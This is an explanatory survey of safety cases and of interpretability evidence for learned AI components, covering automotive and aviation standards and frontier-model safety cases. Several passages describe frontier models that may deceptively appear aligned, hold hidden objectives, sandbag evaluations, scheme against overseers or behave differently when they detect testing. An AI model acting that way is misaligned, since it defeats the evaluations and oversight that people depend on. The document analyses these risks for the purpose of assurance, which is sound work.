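# Interpretability evidence in safety cases for frontier AI models

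## Safety cases, interpretability and what changes with a general-purpose model

A safety case sets out, with evidence for each step, why a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. Nuclear operators, aircraft makers, car companies and armed forces write them, usually before deciding to build, buy, license or switch on a system. Since 2024, researchers have been working out how to write them for frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability available. These models are neural networks, so their behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules written by programmers. Interpretability research examines what happens inside such networks. Its findings seem like natural evidence for a safety case, but the question is how much of the argument they can support.

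Britain's nuclear industry introduced the first formal safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Other industries followed after accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s cast doubt on checking a design against a rulebook, which a developer could satisfy without thinking through how its own plant might fail. With a safety case, reviewers presume that the system is unsafe until the developer convinces them otherwise. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) recount this shift in *Safety cases for frontier AI* and concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work. Practitioners mostly think they do, but critics reply that an adequate case is so hard to write and review that the exercise can produce false assurance.

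### The parts of a safety case

A claim is a statement about a system that can be true or false. Evidence is the test result or analysis that the argument uses, and the argument explains why that evidence supports the claim well enough. Engineers call this scheme CAE, for claims, arguments and evidence. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses it to classify existing AI safety cases.

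Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which originated at the University of York in the early 1990s, draws the same material as a tree. Its current definition is the *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) from the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), an engineers' association registered in England. In GSN a claim is called a goal, a reasoning step a strategy, and a reference to evidence a solution. Context states the circumstances in which a goal should hold, and an assumption is a statement the author deliberately leaves unsupported. A small tree for a camera system that recognises stop signs might run as follows.

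- Goal 1: The stop-sign detector is safe enough for use in this car.
  - Context: the roads, weather and light in which the car may drive itself.
  - Assumption: the camera works normally.
  - Strategy: argue about the conditions the designers planned for, then about departures from them.
    - Goal 2: In the planned conditions, the detector misses no more stop signs than the car's safety target allows.
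      - Solution: miss rate on labelled test photographs.
    - Goal 3: In the planned conditions, the detector does not confuse stop signs with signs that look like them.
      - Solution: error counts for each pair of similar signs.
    - Goal 4: Outside the planned conditions, a runtime monitor raises an alarm and the driver takes over.
      - Solution: results of trials of the monitor.

The layout follows a worked example about construction-site signs in *A Deductive Approach to Safety Assurance* (Herd, Zacchi and Burton, 2024). Goal 3 reflects the point in *On Safety Assurance Case for Deep Learning Based Image Classification* that the argument for a sign classifier has to deal with look-alikes.

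Herd and his co-authors also show how to turn a test score into support for a claim. Their network recognised 500 of 510 construction signs, or 98%. With *r* successes and *s* failures, they assign belief *r*/(*r*+*s*+2), disbelief *s*/(*r*+*s*+2) and uncertainty 2/(*r*+*s*+2), so uncertainty shrinks as tests accumulate. For 510 images, the lower end of the 95% interval is 96.4%. When they added an assumption about the camera that they judged only "very likely" true, and a monitor they assumed they knew nothing about, the lower end for the top goal fell to 89.6%. A reader of the tree can see which boxes caused the drop.

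SCSC states that drawing the tree proves nothing. A reviewer may accept every box and still distrust the line between Goal 2 and its solution, because the test photographs may not resemble the road. At an assurance claim point in GSN, the safety case's writer can attach a side argument to justify trust in a specific piece of evidence, inference or assumption. Sahu and Carlan (2024) show why this is useful in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*. Their stop-sign recogniser was supposed to cope with all weather, and it missed 3.33% of signs in a standard German collection of photographs that had no snow. When they added artificial snow to the images, the miss rate rose to 32.6%.

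### Why trained networks broke the older arguments

Engineers argue that ordinary software is safe by tracing each written requirement to a design, then to particular lines of code, then to tests, and a reviewer can read every step. A learned component, meaning a part of a system whose behaviour comes from training, breaks this chain in two places. First, nobody can specify in terms of pixels what a stop sign looks like, for example, so developers use a large set of labelled photographs in place of a written specification. Second, training produces perhaps millions of numerical weights, in which a reviewer will find no readable rule for recognising a stop sign.

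*Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) reports a 2017 review in which Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki found that about 40% of the software methods in ISO 26262, a leading car-safety standard, did not apply to machine learning. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) separates two causes, the lack of a specification and an unreadable implementation, by scoring how much of the standard's recommended verification and testing still applies in each case. When only the specification is missing, about half of both still applies (0.50 for verification, 0.52 for testing). When only the implementation is unreadable, the score for testing is 0.97, but verification drops to 0.26. Engineers can therefore still test a network they cannot read, but they lose most of their means of checking it by inspection. Interpretability research might fill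 this gap.

The missing specification can be partly supplied, at least for a narrow component. *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements* (Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) starts from the requirement that a whole car stay inside the safe part of the road, with a failure probability below 10⁻⁸ per hour. It derives from this a requirement that the perception system's error in the car's sideways position not exceed 0.66 metres for more than 143 camera frames in a row. From that limit it derives targets for the network that finds lane markings, which must have a recall (the share of real markings it finds) above 0.910 and a precision (the share of reported markings that are real) above 0.995.

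For errors that persist from frame to frame, the engineers' model called for an accuracy of at least 0.973. They used their judgement to settle on 0.889, after allowing for protections elsewhere in the car and for validation results. Others may well dispute that step, but they now have a specific number to challenge, and the engineers set it without defining what a lane marking looks like.

### Ways of looking inside a network

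Interpretability evidence comes from examining a model's activations, weights or causal structure, rather than its outputs alone. Activations are the numbers each layer computes as an input passes through the network. Interpretability methods differ mainly in what the investigator has to know beforehand.

Feature attribution is the least demanding interpretability method. It scores each part of an input by its contribution to the output. For a photograph, the scores form a heat map, so an engineer can see whether the high scores fall on the stop sign or on the pole beneath it. Many versions use the network's internal calculations to produce the scores, but the scores describe the input.

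Concept analysis starts with a concept that people can name, such as a pedestrian. Researchers gather images with and without pedestrians and look for a pattern of activations that separates the two sets. In a stronger version, they also alter the pattern and check whether the output changes. A probe is a similar tool, a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to detect a concept or state. A probe for "deception" in a language model would score each passage of text the model processes. A high score shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it.

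Both approaches can find only what somebody thought to look for. When researchers have no list of concepts, they use sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to represent a model's activations as a few active features out of many, in the hope that each feature has a meaning people can name. People or other AI models then label each feature by studying the inputs that activate it most strongly. Circuit tracing maps how these features influence one another from input to output. Researchers test a link by suppressing or changing one feature and observing what changes downstream.

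The most convenient results come from tools that turn activations into text. Researchers train a language model to take another model's activations as input and describe their content in ordinary sentences, which a safety reviewer can read without specialist training. But the model that writes the descriptions is also a trained network, so the reviewer has to consider whether it is reliable too.

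All of these differ from reading a model's written reasoning. Many frontier models write pages of reasoning before they answer, which is often useful to someone checking for trouble. But this reasoning is still output, and like any explanation it may lack faithfulness, meaning that it may not describe what actually caused the answer. A probe can also mislead, but for other reasons, so if a safety case calls both "the model's thoughts", its readers can't tell which kind of failure to look for.

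### How safety cases came to frontier AI

Joshua Clymer and three co-authors published an early framework for AI safety cases in 2024. That year, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) announced a research programme on them. AISI reasoned that the models of the day lacked the capabilities for certain severe risks, such as irreversible loss of human control, so a developer could argue from tests showing what a model was unable to do. Much more capable models might need other arguments. Anthropic's policy sketch for a higher safety level already included "affirmative cases", and one level of Google DeepMind's deployment safeguards already called for a safety case validated by a red team (a group of hired attackers).

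AISI also sketched, "for intuition only", where interpretability might fit. In two of its three arrangements, investigators use interpretability only to detect misalignment, meaning aims that the developers did not intend the model to have. In those two, either a red team or some other evidence has to support the accuracy of the detection. In the third, developers use interpretability to remove the misalignment.

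Buhl and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI described what a complete safety case would contain: objectives, arguments, evidence, and the scope within which the case holds. In their example, the objective is to keep the yearly probability that the system causes an event with at least 1,000 deaths below one in ten million. The example uses an inability argument, in which experts help set red lines for dangerous capabilities and evaluations show that the model does not cross them. If a model crosses a red line, the developer has to argue that safeguards will hold or that the model will not use its capabilities to cause catastrophe. Evidence from inside the model would be most useful for this last claim, because it concerns what the model is disposed to do in situations nobody has tested.

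Buhl, Hilton and colleagues wrote in a later piece for AISI, *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, that full and correct safety cases were not yet possible. They did not know how to word the top-level claim, how far evaluations generalise, or whether future models might "sandbag" (deliberately underperform in evaluations).

Feakins and colleagues at York, where GSN originated, then sharply criticised the frontier AI literature for using the name and prestige of safety cases while omitting much of the method. In established practice, a safety case begins with development and lasts until decommissioning. It rests on a systematic search for hazards, steps to remove or reduce each one, and a record of who accepted the remaining risk. Frontier AI safety cases are mostly made at the point of release, and they amount to a claim that the developer looked for problems and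 found none. Feakins and colleagues write that no other safety-critical industry would accept that. Aircraft engines are safe to fly because of engineering decisions throughout their development, and bird-strike tests are one step among many. If the techniques do not carry over to frontier AI, decades of success in other industries are no reason to expect success there.

Their own GSN tree covers two hazardous events: deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' aims while holding different ones, and the ability to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For each event, they set separate goals for development, deployment and post-deployment.

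The complaint about timing is sound, and it matters for interpretability. A finding from the middle of training can still change the training, whereas one from the week before release can do little more than support the decision or delay it. The engine comparison is weaker, because it assumes that engineers know which design decision prevents which failure. Lee and colleagues point out that developers discover the capabilities of these models after training rather than defining them beforehand. A developer could document every choice about data and training and still be unable to say which of them rules out a hidden objective, an aim that a model pursues without showing it in ordinary use or testing. The York authors partly concede this when they expect many quantitative methods from safety engineering to work poorly on such systems. They also fault a template on cyberattacks for placing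 evidence directly under a claim with no argument between them. This smaller objection seems overdone, because GSN permits a goal to rest directly on a solution.

Practice has moved slowly since. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) consider a hypothetical robotics company that wants a frontier model to write its product code. The company would benefit from a safety case for the model as a component, which it could incorporate into its own safety case. Barrett and colleagues found that developers do not currently provide such cases, and for their trial they adapted a published Google DeepMind case about scheming (a model covertly working against its overseers). They also warn that because people now use AI to generate safety documents, a coherent document is no longer proof that anybody understands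 the system.

### Four conditions for carrying an argument over

Herd and colleagues write the promise behind their sign classifier as a contract, taken from earlier work by Burton:

∀*i* ∈ *I*: *A*(*i*) ⇒ *G*(*i*, *M*(*i*))

A contract for a model *M* requires its output to satisfy the guarantees *G* for every input *i* that satisfies the assumptions *A*. Showing that the contract holds requires a specification to compare the system with (*G*), a bounded operating domain (*A*), a method validated on known cases, and a system that does not behave differently because it is being tested. A road-sign detector largely meets these four conditions, but a frontier model may fail any of them.

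Without a specification, investigators have nothing to check an interpretability finding against. A heat map centred on the pole is worrying because everyone knows a stop-sign detector should respond to the sign itself. Developers train a frontier model on a low-level objective such as predicting the next piece of text, and no full description of correct behaviour exists. They can write down that the model should be honest, but investigators still won't know which internal features an honest model has, or which of the thousands they find should cause alarm.

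The car industry defines the boundary of a driving function by its operational design domain, the conditions it was designed for, including weather, geography and time of day. Sahu and Carlan could notice that snow was missing because somebody had written "all weather conditions". Developers typically release a frontier model to a large public that may ask it anything. Customers then add their own tools, documents and instructions, and the supplier may update the model without telling them. The sample case from the Centre for the Governance of AI limits how long the argument lasts, but not the range of uses. It allows for a year of expected improvement in prompting and surrounding software, plus a set amount of further training, after which the developer must write a new case.

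Validation on known cases shows where a monitor works and where it fails. The stop-sign study included a runtime monitor that reads the network's internal activation patterns and filters out images that look unfamiliar. Among the snowy images that passed the filter, the miss rate was 7.9%, down from 32.6%. The same monitor helped very little against images with deliberately misleading noise, where false detections of stop signs fell from 25.82% to about 22.5%. The researchers could measure this difference because they had the right answer for every picture. No comparable collection exists of frontier models known with certainty to have or lack a hidden objective that arose by itself. Researchers can train a hidden objective into a model and test whether a tool finds it, but they must then argue that the planted objective resembles a natural one. AISI made the general point that trusting a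 search that finds nothing requires a positive argument that the search was reliable.

A frontier model can pick up cues in a prompt that it is probably being evaluated, and its behaviour can change as a result. A road-sign detector does not react to being tested. Its test photographs may be badly chosen, but it processes a given photograph the same way in the laboratory and on the road. Much of the appeal of interpretability for frontier models comes from this problem, since activations might reveal what a model's answers conceal. But the model may also have recognised the test when those activations were recorded, so an investigator who wants to use them as evidence about ordinary use has to show that the recognition made no difference.

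## How automotive standards treat explainability

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes three documents that apply to learned components in cars. ISO 26262 covers systems that malfunction, ISO 21448 covers systems that work as designed but perform too poorly to be safe, and ISO/PAS 8800 extends both to AI. Engineers wrote them with narrow components such as sign detectors in mind, but they still had to consider whether a safety case can rely on tests of a network's outputs or whether someone must also examine its internals. Nobody has settled that question for frontier models.

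### ISO 26262 and malfunctions

ISO 26262 covers hazards that arise when a car's electrical or electronic systems malfunction. Engineers list the hazards, set safety goals to address them, and refine the goals into hardware and software requirements. Each safety requirement has an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), a risk level from A to D, and higher levels require more rigorous development. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* counts 83 methods in Part 6, which covers software, from coding guidelines to unit tests. They are based on the principle that sufficiently rigorous development reduces the risk from software failures to an acceptable level. This principle does not depend on measuring how often the finished program fails.

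Code review therefore carries much of the weight, which is why an unreadable network lowers Salay and Czarnecki's score for verification far more than their score for testing. For each ASIL *a*, the score is

*S*(*a*) = Σ *C*(*m*) *R*(*m*, *a*) / Σ *R*(*m*, *a*)

where both sums run over the methods *m*. *C*(*m*) is 1 if the method still works and 0 if it does not. *R*(*m*, *a*) is 1 for a recommended method and 2 for a highly recommended one. The published figures are averages over the four levels.

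Salay and Czarnecki add that a person reviewing a trained pedestrian classifier step by step could recognise bad logic even without a specification, because everyone is an expert on what pedestrians look like. So if interpretability tools made such a network readable, engineers could regain some of the lost inspection methods. This would help less with a frontier model that designs proteins or writes cryptographic code, since few reviewers would recognise bad logic in those subjects.

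The 2018 edition of ISO 26262 is still current. The comment period on a working draft of the third edition closed on 3 March 2026, according to ISO's project entry for *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 1*. UL, an American safety-testing company, predicted in *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024) that the new edition would adapt Part 6 to machine learning and not appear before 2027.

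### ISO 21448 and failures without a fault

ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that can arise when nothing in the car is broken, such as a detector missing a stop sign. It calls this area "safety of the intended functionality", or SOTIF. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues at Bosch, 2024) explains the standard's model of cause and effect. A triggering condition activates a functional insufficiency, meaning a weakness in some part of the system. The weakness produces a wrong output, which may lead to hazardous behaviour by the car. In one of the paper's examples, the triggering condition is an adversarial patch, a pattern designed to fool neural networks. The network is brittle against such patterns, so it misses a stop sign and the car drives through the junction.

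In another example, the network meets a type of stop sign that was absent from its training data. If it mistakes the sign for a different one that also requires stopping, the mistake creates no danger. An engineer who finds an odd feature inside a network has therefore found at most a possible cause of harm, and still has to show that it can lead to harm. But engineers have a practical reason to look for causes as well as count errors. Abrecht and colleagues point out that the same wrong output can have several causes, each with its own remedy. Adding snowy photographs to the training data, for example, will not help a network that misses signs because of adversarial patches.

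ISO 21448 also requires developers to validate that the remaining risk from unknown scenarios is acceptable, and to monitor cars in the field for new risks. Developers can do both without examining the network's internals. They also need a numerical acceptance criterion for each safety goal. In *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, Burton (2022) works out which kinds of evidence could show that a learned component meets this criterion.

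Burton begins with the contract of assumptions *A* and guarantees *G* that Herd and colleagues later used. Nobody can prove that a model meets it for every possible camera image, so Burton replaces it with a probability. If *P*(*i*) is the probability of meeting input *i* on the road, the system is acceptably safe when

[Σ *P*(*i*) over all *i* that satisfy *A* and *G*] / [Σ *P*(*i*) over all *i* that satisfy *A*] ≥ *AC*

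where *AC* is the lowest tolerable probability that the model meets its guarantees. Engineers never know *P* exactly for a real road. They therefore measure a failure rate λ, the share of test inputs satisfying *A* for which the output breaks *G*, and check that 1 − λ > *AC*. The calculation treats all test inputs as equally likely, so it is only as good as the match between the test set and the road.

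Burton then divides the evidence into four categories:

- direct measurement of the failure rate, for example by testing the system as a black box
- evaluation of the model's insufficiencies, including how its errors cluster, what triggers them and how well it withstands small changes to the input
- operation-time measures, such as comparing the camera's detections with radar
- design-time measures, such as better training data or tighter limits on where the car may drive itself

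Burton argues that black-box testing will typically not be enough, because the road is too complex and failures do not occur evenly across inputs. Engineers also need evidence about the model's insufficiencies, and Burton places most interpretability evidence in this category, under "introspective measures". These play a supporting role, since they may not measure anything that leads directly to errors but can add confidence to analyses that do. Burton's example is a heat map that helps engineers see why a network failed on certain images. The operation-time measures also include using unusual internal activations to detect unfamiliar inputs.

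Burton requires any property that engineers measure in a model to correspond to a weakness that could cause a safety failure. Engineers must also argue that the property, the method of measuring it and the remaining failures are clearly correlated. An internal measurement might meet these requirements in one row of Burton's table for a pedestrian detector, which covers false detections caused by spurious correlations in the training data. The metric is "conceptual disentanglement", roughly how cleanly the network keeps different concepts apart, so concept-level evidence would be the main measurement rather than a supplement. However, the row has no target value, and engineers would need data linking disentanglement to false detections on the road to set one.

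Carmakers can collect data on false detections because these are common and mostly harmless in testing. Developers of frontier models would need a similar record of failures to show that an internal feature predicts them, but they hope the most serious failures never happen.

### Where PAS 8800 places interpretability

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) adapts both earlier standards to AI. It is a Publicly Available Specification, which ISO can issue faster than a full standard. Its introduction says that AI has too many uses and changes too quickly for detailed requirements on processes or products. Each project must instead build its own assurance argument, in effect a safety case for the vehicle's AI elements. The specification includes a causal model of AI errors, as Burton had proposed. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025)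 notes that the safety focus moves from the implementation to data and tooling. This makes a network that engineers cannot interpret easier to accept, because they can still inspect the dataset.

ISO documents contain normative and informative text. Normative text includes the requirements, which use the word "shall" and which a company must meet to claim conformity. Informative text offers explanations and examples that the company may disregard. The main clauses of PAS 8800 contain its requirements, and ISO labels all eight annexes, A to H, informative.

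Clause 8, in the main text, concerns assurance arguments and has a subsection on "categories of evidence". The verification requirements appear in Hawkins (2025), *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*. Developers must provide evidence that the system conforms to its safety requirements and evidence for "confidence in the absence of unintended functionality and properties". Interpretability seems well suited to providing the second kind of evidence. For example, if a stop-sign detector responds to poles, its test score may not reveal this unintended property. But developers can choose how to reach the required confidence.

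ISO's draft of August 2024 puts methods for looking inside a network in its annexes. The contents list for Annex G includes "Verifying feature selection", "Attention or saliency maps" and "Interpretable latent features". Saliency maps are heat maps of the kind feature attribution produces, and latent features are quantities that a network computes internally. The draft groups all of these under training safety measures, alongside transfer learning and data augmentation. That placement suggests they are meant more for building a better network than for proving something about a finished one. Judging by the page numbers, the entries on saliency maps and latent features together fill less than a page.

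Annex F concerns identifying software units within neural networks. ISO 26262 has many methods for designing, checking and testing individual units, but a neural network has no obvious units. If engineers could show that a group of neurons has a defined job, they might be able to apply those methods to it. *Output Type Before Quality* (Priyadershi, Pitale and colleagues, 2026) reports that Annex D discusses explainability as one of the safety-related properties of AI systems.

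### A stop-sign detector without explainability evidence

BSI, Britain's national standards body, published Hawkins's worked example in January 2025. Hawkins specialises in safety cases for AI at the University of York and sits on the BSI committee that mirrors ISO's work on PAS 8800. The example follows a camera-based sign detector through the AI safety lifecycle and builds the assurance argument piece by piece.

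Analysis of the whole vehicle yields three safety requirements for the stop sign detector. When a stop sign on the planned path is within 80 metres, the detector must find it, in the correct location, in 95% of video frames. Where there is no stop sign, the probability of a false detection must be below 1% per frame. The detector must also place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position. Missing a sign in 5% of frames can be tolerable because the camera captures each sign many times as the car approaches, which gives the car's decision software several chances to respond.

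Hawkins turns these into a single target for the network, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. This common score for object detectors reflects missed objects, false detections and badly placed boxes. Because it measures the overlap between predicted and true boxes, not distance, engineers still have to show that a network meeting the target also meets the 1.2-metre limit. A robustness requirement applies the target across several levels of rain, fog, glare and ambient light, and to signs that are damaged or partly hidden.

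The dataset must meet five requirements. Its images must represent what the car's own camera would record, and the signs must be ones found on British roads. Each bounding box must enclose the whole sign, including any hidden part. The dataset must also contain equal numbers of each sign and cover every viable combination of the listed conditions.

The available data consisted of about 52,000 images from German roads, in 43 classes, taken with a different but comparable camera. In the example, the team removes signs that do not apply in Britain, merges rare wildlife warnings into one class, and discards surplus speed-limit signs. It also adds synthetic images because too few of the originals show heavy rain. The requirement to cover combinations is hard to meet because the listed levels produce 1,728 combinations, including impossible ones, and one image of each for all 43 classes would take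 about 74,000 images.

The team uses YOLO ("you only look once"), a well-known type of detector, and starts from the weights of a network previously used in an autonomous truck. It trains many candidates, keeps those that meet the performance and robustness requirements on internal test data, and selects the one with the best trade-off between missed signs and false detections. People who took no part in development then assemble a separate verification dataset with especially hard cases, such as partly hidden signs in fog and low light.

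For the robustness tests, Hawkins uses DeepCert, a method that combines testing with formal verification (mathematical proof that a property holds). The engineers increase the haze in the images, as a substitute for fog, to find where the model stops meeting its target. The selected model maintains a mean average precision of 0.9 up to a haze level of 0.5. To complete the argument, someone would still have to match that level to the fog categories in the robustness requirement.

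The argument in Hawkins's text runs from safety requirements to verification without any explainability evidence, such as heat maps, feature checks or interpretable latent features. Hawkins cautions that the example covers a single pass through the lifecycle and does not address every requirement in PAS 8800, so it does not prove that an assessor would accept such an argument for a real car. But Hawkins, a specialist in the field, evidently thought the argument could be compelling without evidence from inside the network.

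### Whether internal evidence should be optional

The example is weakest on unintended functionality. Suppose that nearly all the German photographs show stop signs on the same kind of metal pole, and the network has learned to rely partly on the pole. It could then pass every test built from those photographs, including tests with added haze. A heat map might reveal the problem in minutes. Engineers would probably confirm it by editing the poles out of some images and measuring the score again, and they would include the new score in the safety case. For a narrow detector, inspecting the network's internals is mostly a quick way to decide what to test next, so it seems reasonable to leave the method optional.

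That reasoning applies poorly to frontier models. If investigators find an internal feature that seems to represent a plan to deceive, they may have no realistic and safe test to confirm it, so the argument might have to rely more on the internal finding itself.

One requirement Hawkins lists comes closer to making internal analysis compulsory. Developers must perform a safety analysis of the AI system's outputs and, "where reasonably practicable", of its architectural elements. An architectural element could be a large block, such as the image pre-processing or the sign classifier, in which case nobody needs to examine individual neurons. It could also be something smaller within the network. What is reasonably practicable will also change. If interpretability tools become cheap and reliable, a company will find it harder to justify not using them, even if ISO keeps the same wording.

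Priyadershi and colleagues at the chipmaker NVIDIA argue that PAS 8800 already requires more than common explainability methods can provide. Clause 6.7.1 describes a chain in which a triggering condition activates a fault or insufficiency, which causes an error that can spread through the AI system. Clauses 13.3.1 to 13.3.3 require a safety analysis that identifies those errors, faults and insufficiencies. They conclude that a safety case needs directed chains of cause and effect. The most common method in an earlier survey of 84 papers on explainable automated driving was SHAP, a form of feature attribution. SHAP produces a ranked list, which does not show cause and effect even if the ranking is accurate.

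To find out where this matters, they derived 19 criteria for seven lifecycle stages from the three ISO documents and AMLAS, York's guidance on assuring machine learning. They then scored six explanation methods on each criterion, giving 2 points if the method's type of output could satisfy it fully, 1 if partly and 0 if not at all. For each stage, they subtracted the best non-causal score from the best causal score and divided by the maximum possible score. At hazard identification, a structural causal model (a graph whose arrows run from causes to effects) scored 8 out of 8. The best non-causal method, which explains an output by showing what change to the input would alter it, scored 3, a gap of 62.5%. The gap was 50% for both data management and incident investigation. At the other four stages, causal methods had no advantage.

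These results depend heavily on interpretation. The engineers did the scoring themselves and used Judea Pearl's strict sense of causal evidence, in which a causal claim is about what would happen if someone intervened to change a variable. They acknowledge that other readings of the clauses would favour causal methods less. A safety engineer might reasonably think a well-argued account of why the detector failed is enough.

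Their own trial also shows that evidence of the right type can still be wrong. They took 1,996 real driving clips, added seven kinds of disturbance such as fog, darkness and motion blur, and recorded how a driving model's chosen path changed. At the strictest statistical threshold, their fitted causal model linked only three of the seven disturbances to changes in the path, while a simple comparison of clean and disturbed clips detected an effect for all seven. When they tried to identify the responsible disturbance from its downstream effects, they were right 30.4% of the time, compared with 30.8% for always guessing the most common one. SHAP, which they judge inadmissible as primary causal evidence, ranked the right disturbance among its top five features in 52.9% of the matched "silent failures", cases in which the path changed but the driving model's written reasons did not.

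Even if Priyadershi and colleagues read the clauses correctly, they have not shown that the clauses require anyone to look inside a network. Their causal model links disturbances in the images to changes in the car's path, and engineers can study that link by altering inputs and observing outputs. Their reading would require causal evidence, whatever its source. Interpretability evidence could qualify if researchers changed an internal feature and observed the effect on behaviour, but a heat map or a probe's score would not be enough by itself.

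### Language models and the next editions

Carmakers are also considering large language models, but the existing documents are less useful for these. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) sketches a GSN argument for a vehicle containing such a model, with delayed steering as the hazardous event, and finds the solutions in PAS 8800 and ISO 21448 incomplete. PAS 8800 has only a few short sections on value alignment, which means making a model's aims match what people want. One of its suggestions is reward modelling, which the paper equates with further training on feedback from people or other AI models. Such training may improve a model's behaviour, but developers would need other evidence to show that it had removed a hidden objective. The August 2024 draft from ISO has a section on "alignment of intention", again in the informative Annex G.

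PAS 8800 also assumes that engineers have already translated the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into measurable targets for the AI component. In the stop-sign example, the 95% and 1.2-metre targets were set before anyone trained a network. According to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving*, engineers have not yet done this translation even for Level 3 systems, in which the car drives itself under certain conditions and a person takes over on request. A developer adapting PAS 8800 to a frontier model would first have to produce equivalent targets for a system with far more uses.

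Two other documents address the vehicle as a whole. UL 4600 covers vehicles that operate without human supervision. Unlike its publisher's traditional standards, it requires developers to build a safety case, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023). The third edition, from March 2023, is current. ISO/TS 5083, *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* (2025), gives guidance on designing automated driving systems and demonstrating their safety, and its Annex B applies PAS 8800 to them. ISO published it in April 2025 and marked it for revision that December.

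PAS 8800 is due for replacement too. ISO marked it for revision in February 2026 and has abandoned a plan to replace it with a two-part PAS. On 7 October 2026, ISO registered projects for the first two parts of *Road Vehicles — AI Safety*, a full International Standard, which has a more formal status than a PAS. Part 1 will define terms and concepts, and Part 2 will set general requirements for all types of AI. Later parts will add detail for particular methods such as machine learning. If ISO requires developers to examine a neural network's internals, it will probably do so in one of those later parts, because Part 2 must also apply to AI systems that contain no neural network.

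## How aviation, medical and general safety standards treat explainability

Carmakers can treat explainability methods as optional, because ISO put them in the informative annexes of PAS 8800. Europe's aviation regulator, by contrast, wants every safety-related AI system to be explainable. It separates explanations that help engineers and investigators understand a model from those that help a pilot or air traffic controller decide what to do with its output. Medical regulators concentrate on the second use. The difference matters for a safety case because an explanation can help someone make a good decision without proving much about the model.

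### Explanations for engineers and for crews

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) concept paper *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications* (Issue 02, 2024) defines explainability as the capability to give people "understandable, reliable, and relevant information" on how an application produces its results, in suitable detail and at a suitable time. The paper covers Level 1 systems, which assist a person who makes every decision, and Level 2 systems, which can also choose and carry out actions while a person oversees them and can override them.

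Whether an explanation is suitable depends on its audience. "Development and post-ops" explainability is for engineers, certification authorities and accident investigators, who want to know how inputs cause outputs, where the model stops working and whether it has learned a bias. "Operational" explainability is for the people who use the system, such as pilots, controllers and maintenance engineers. A controller with two aircraft converging may need to know that the system has not taken a storm into account, but has no use for a picture of a network's internal features.

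EASA expects engineers to need explanations at every level of automation, in more depth for more critical systems. Crews' needs depend on what the system does. A display that makes nearby traffic easier to see (Level 1A) only has to meet the existing rules for flight decks. If a system helps someone choose a course of action (Level 1B), the applicant has to work out what explanation that person needs.

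The agency is careful about trust, since an explanation that warns the crew of a system malfunction should lower their trust in the system. A survey in which pilots report more confidence after seeing explanations is therefore weak evidence that the explanations are good.

The paper has nine objectives for explanations to engineers and investigators, numbered EXP-01 to EXP-09. Under the first three, the applicant should list who needs explanations, describe what each group needs, and document the methods that will meet those needs. At a minimum, the explanations should strengthen the link between input and output, help detect remaining bias, and help show that there is no unintended behaviour. Interpretability evidence would contribute most to the last aim, which closely matches what developers should show about unintended functionality under PAS 8800.

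The other six objectives need little or no interpretability. The system must indicate how confident it is in its output, monitor whether its inputs, outputs and confidence stay within set limits, and record what happened. For accident investigation, the recording should allow investigators to reconstruct the exact sequence of inputs and outputs, and an airborne system should store it in memory that survives a crash. EASA does not ask for a recording of the network's activations, but an investigator could probably recover them by running the recorded inputs through the same frozen model. With a frontier model, this would work only if the supplier had kept the exact version, along with the instructions, tool results and random choices that shaped its answer.

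EASA points to earlier work with Daedalean, a company that develops vision systems for aircraft, for examples of suitable methods. Engineers can explain a whole image network by visualising the patterns its filters respond to, or by finding the inputs that most strongly activate part of it. Researchers label the features of a sparse autoencoder in much the same way. Engineers can explain a single output by using saliency maps or by building a simpler approximation of the model around the input that produced it. The agency calls the list illustrative and expects better techniques to emerge.

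Aviation Week's *Daedalean Advances First AI Applications With EASA Project* describes an unintended behaviour from the joint work, in which an aircraft-detection network mistook a traffic cone for a helicopter. Its training images included the Robinson R66, whose rotor pylon has a similar triangular shape. An ordinary test would have counted one false detection. Engineers who know the likely cause can also test the network on tents, church spires and other triangular objects, and check whether it misses helicopters without such a pylon.

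### Learning assurance comes first

EASA makes explainability depend on what it calls learning assurance. This is planned work to give confidence that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process, so that the component meets its requirements and copes with unfamiliar data. It replaces much of the tracing from requirements to code, which no longer works for trained networks. It covers selecting and labelling data, training the model, checking the trained model, and transferring it to the aircraft computer that will run it. Engineers draw the process as a W because it adds a V for data and training to the traditional V for design and verification.

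Some older measures of test thoroughness do not work for neural networks. Software testers normally record how much of a program their tests exercise. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that a single test case can exercise an entire neural network. Full coverage therefore shows almost nothing about how thoroughly the network has been tested.

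One of EASA's replacements is a generalisation bound, a limit on how much worse a model could perform on new data than on its test data. A simple version comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics. Suppose engineers test a finished model on *n* independent samples and measure an error rate *R̂*. The true error rate *R* then satisfies

*P*( *R* ≤ *R̂* + √(ln(1/δ) / 2*n*) ) ≥ 1 − δ

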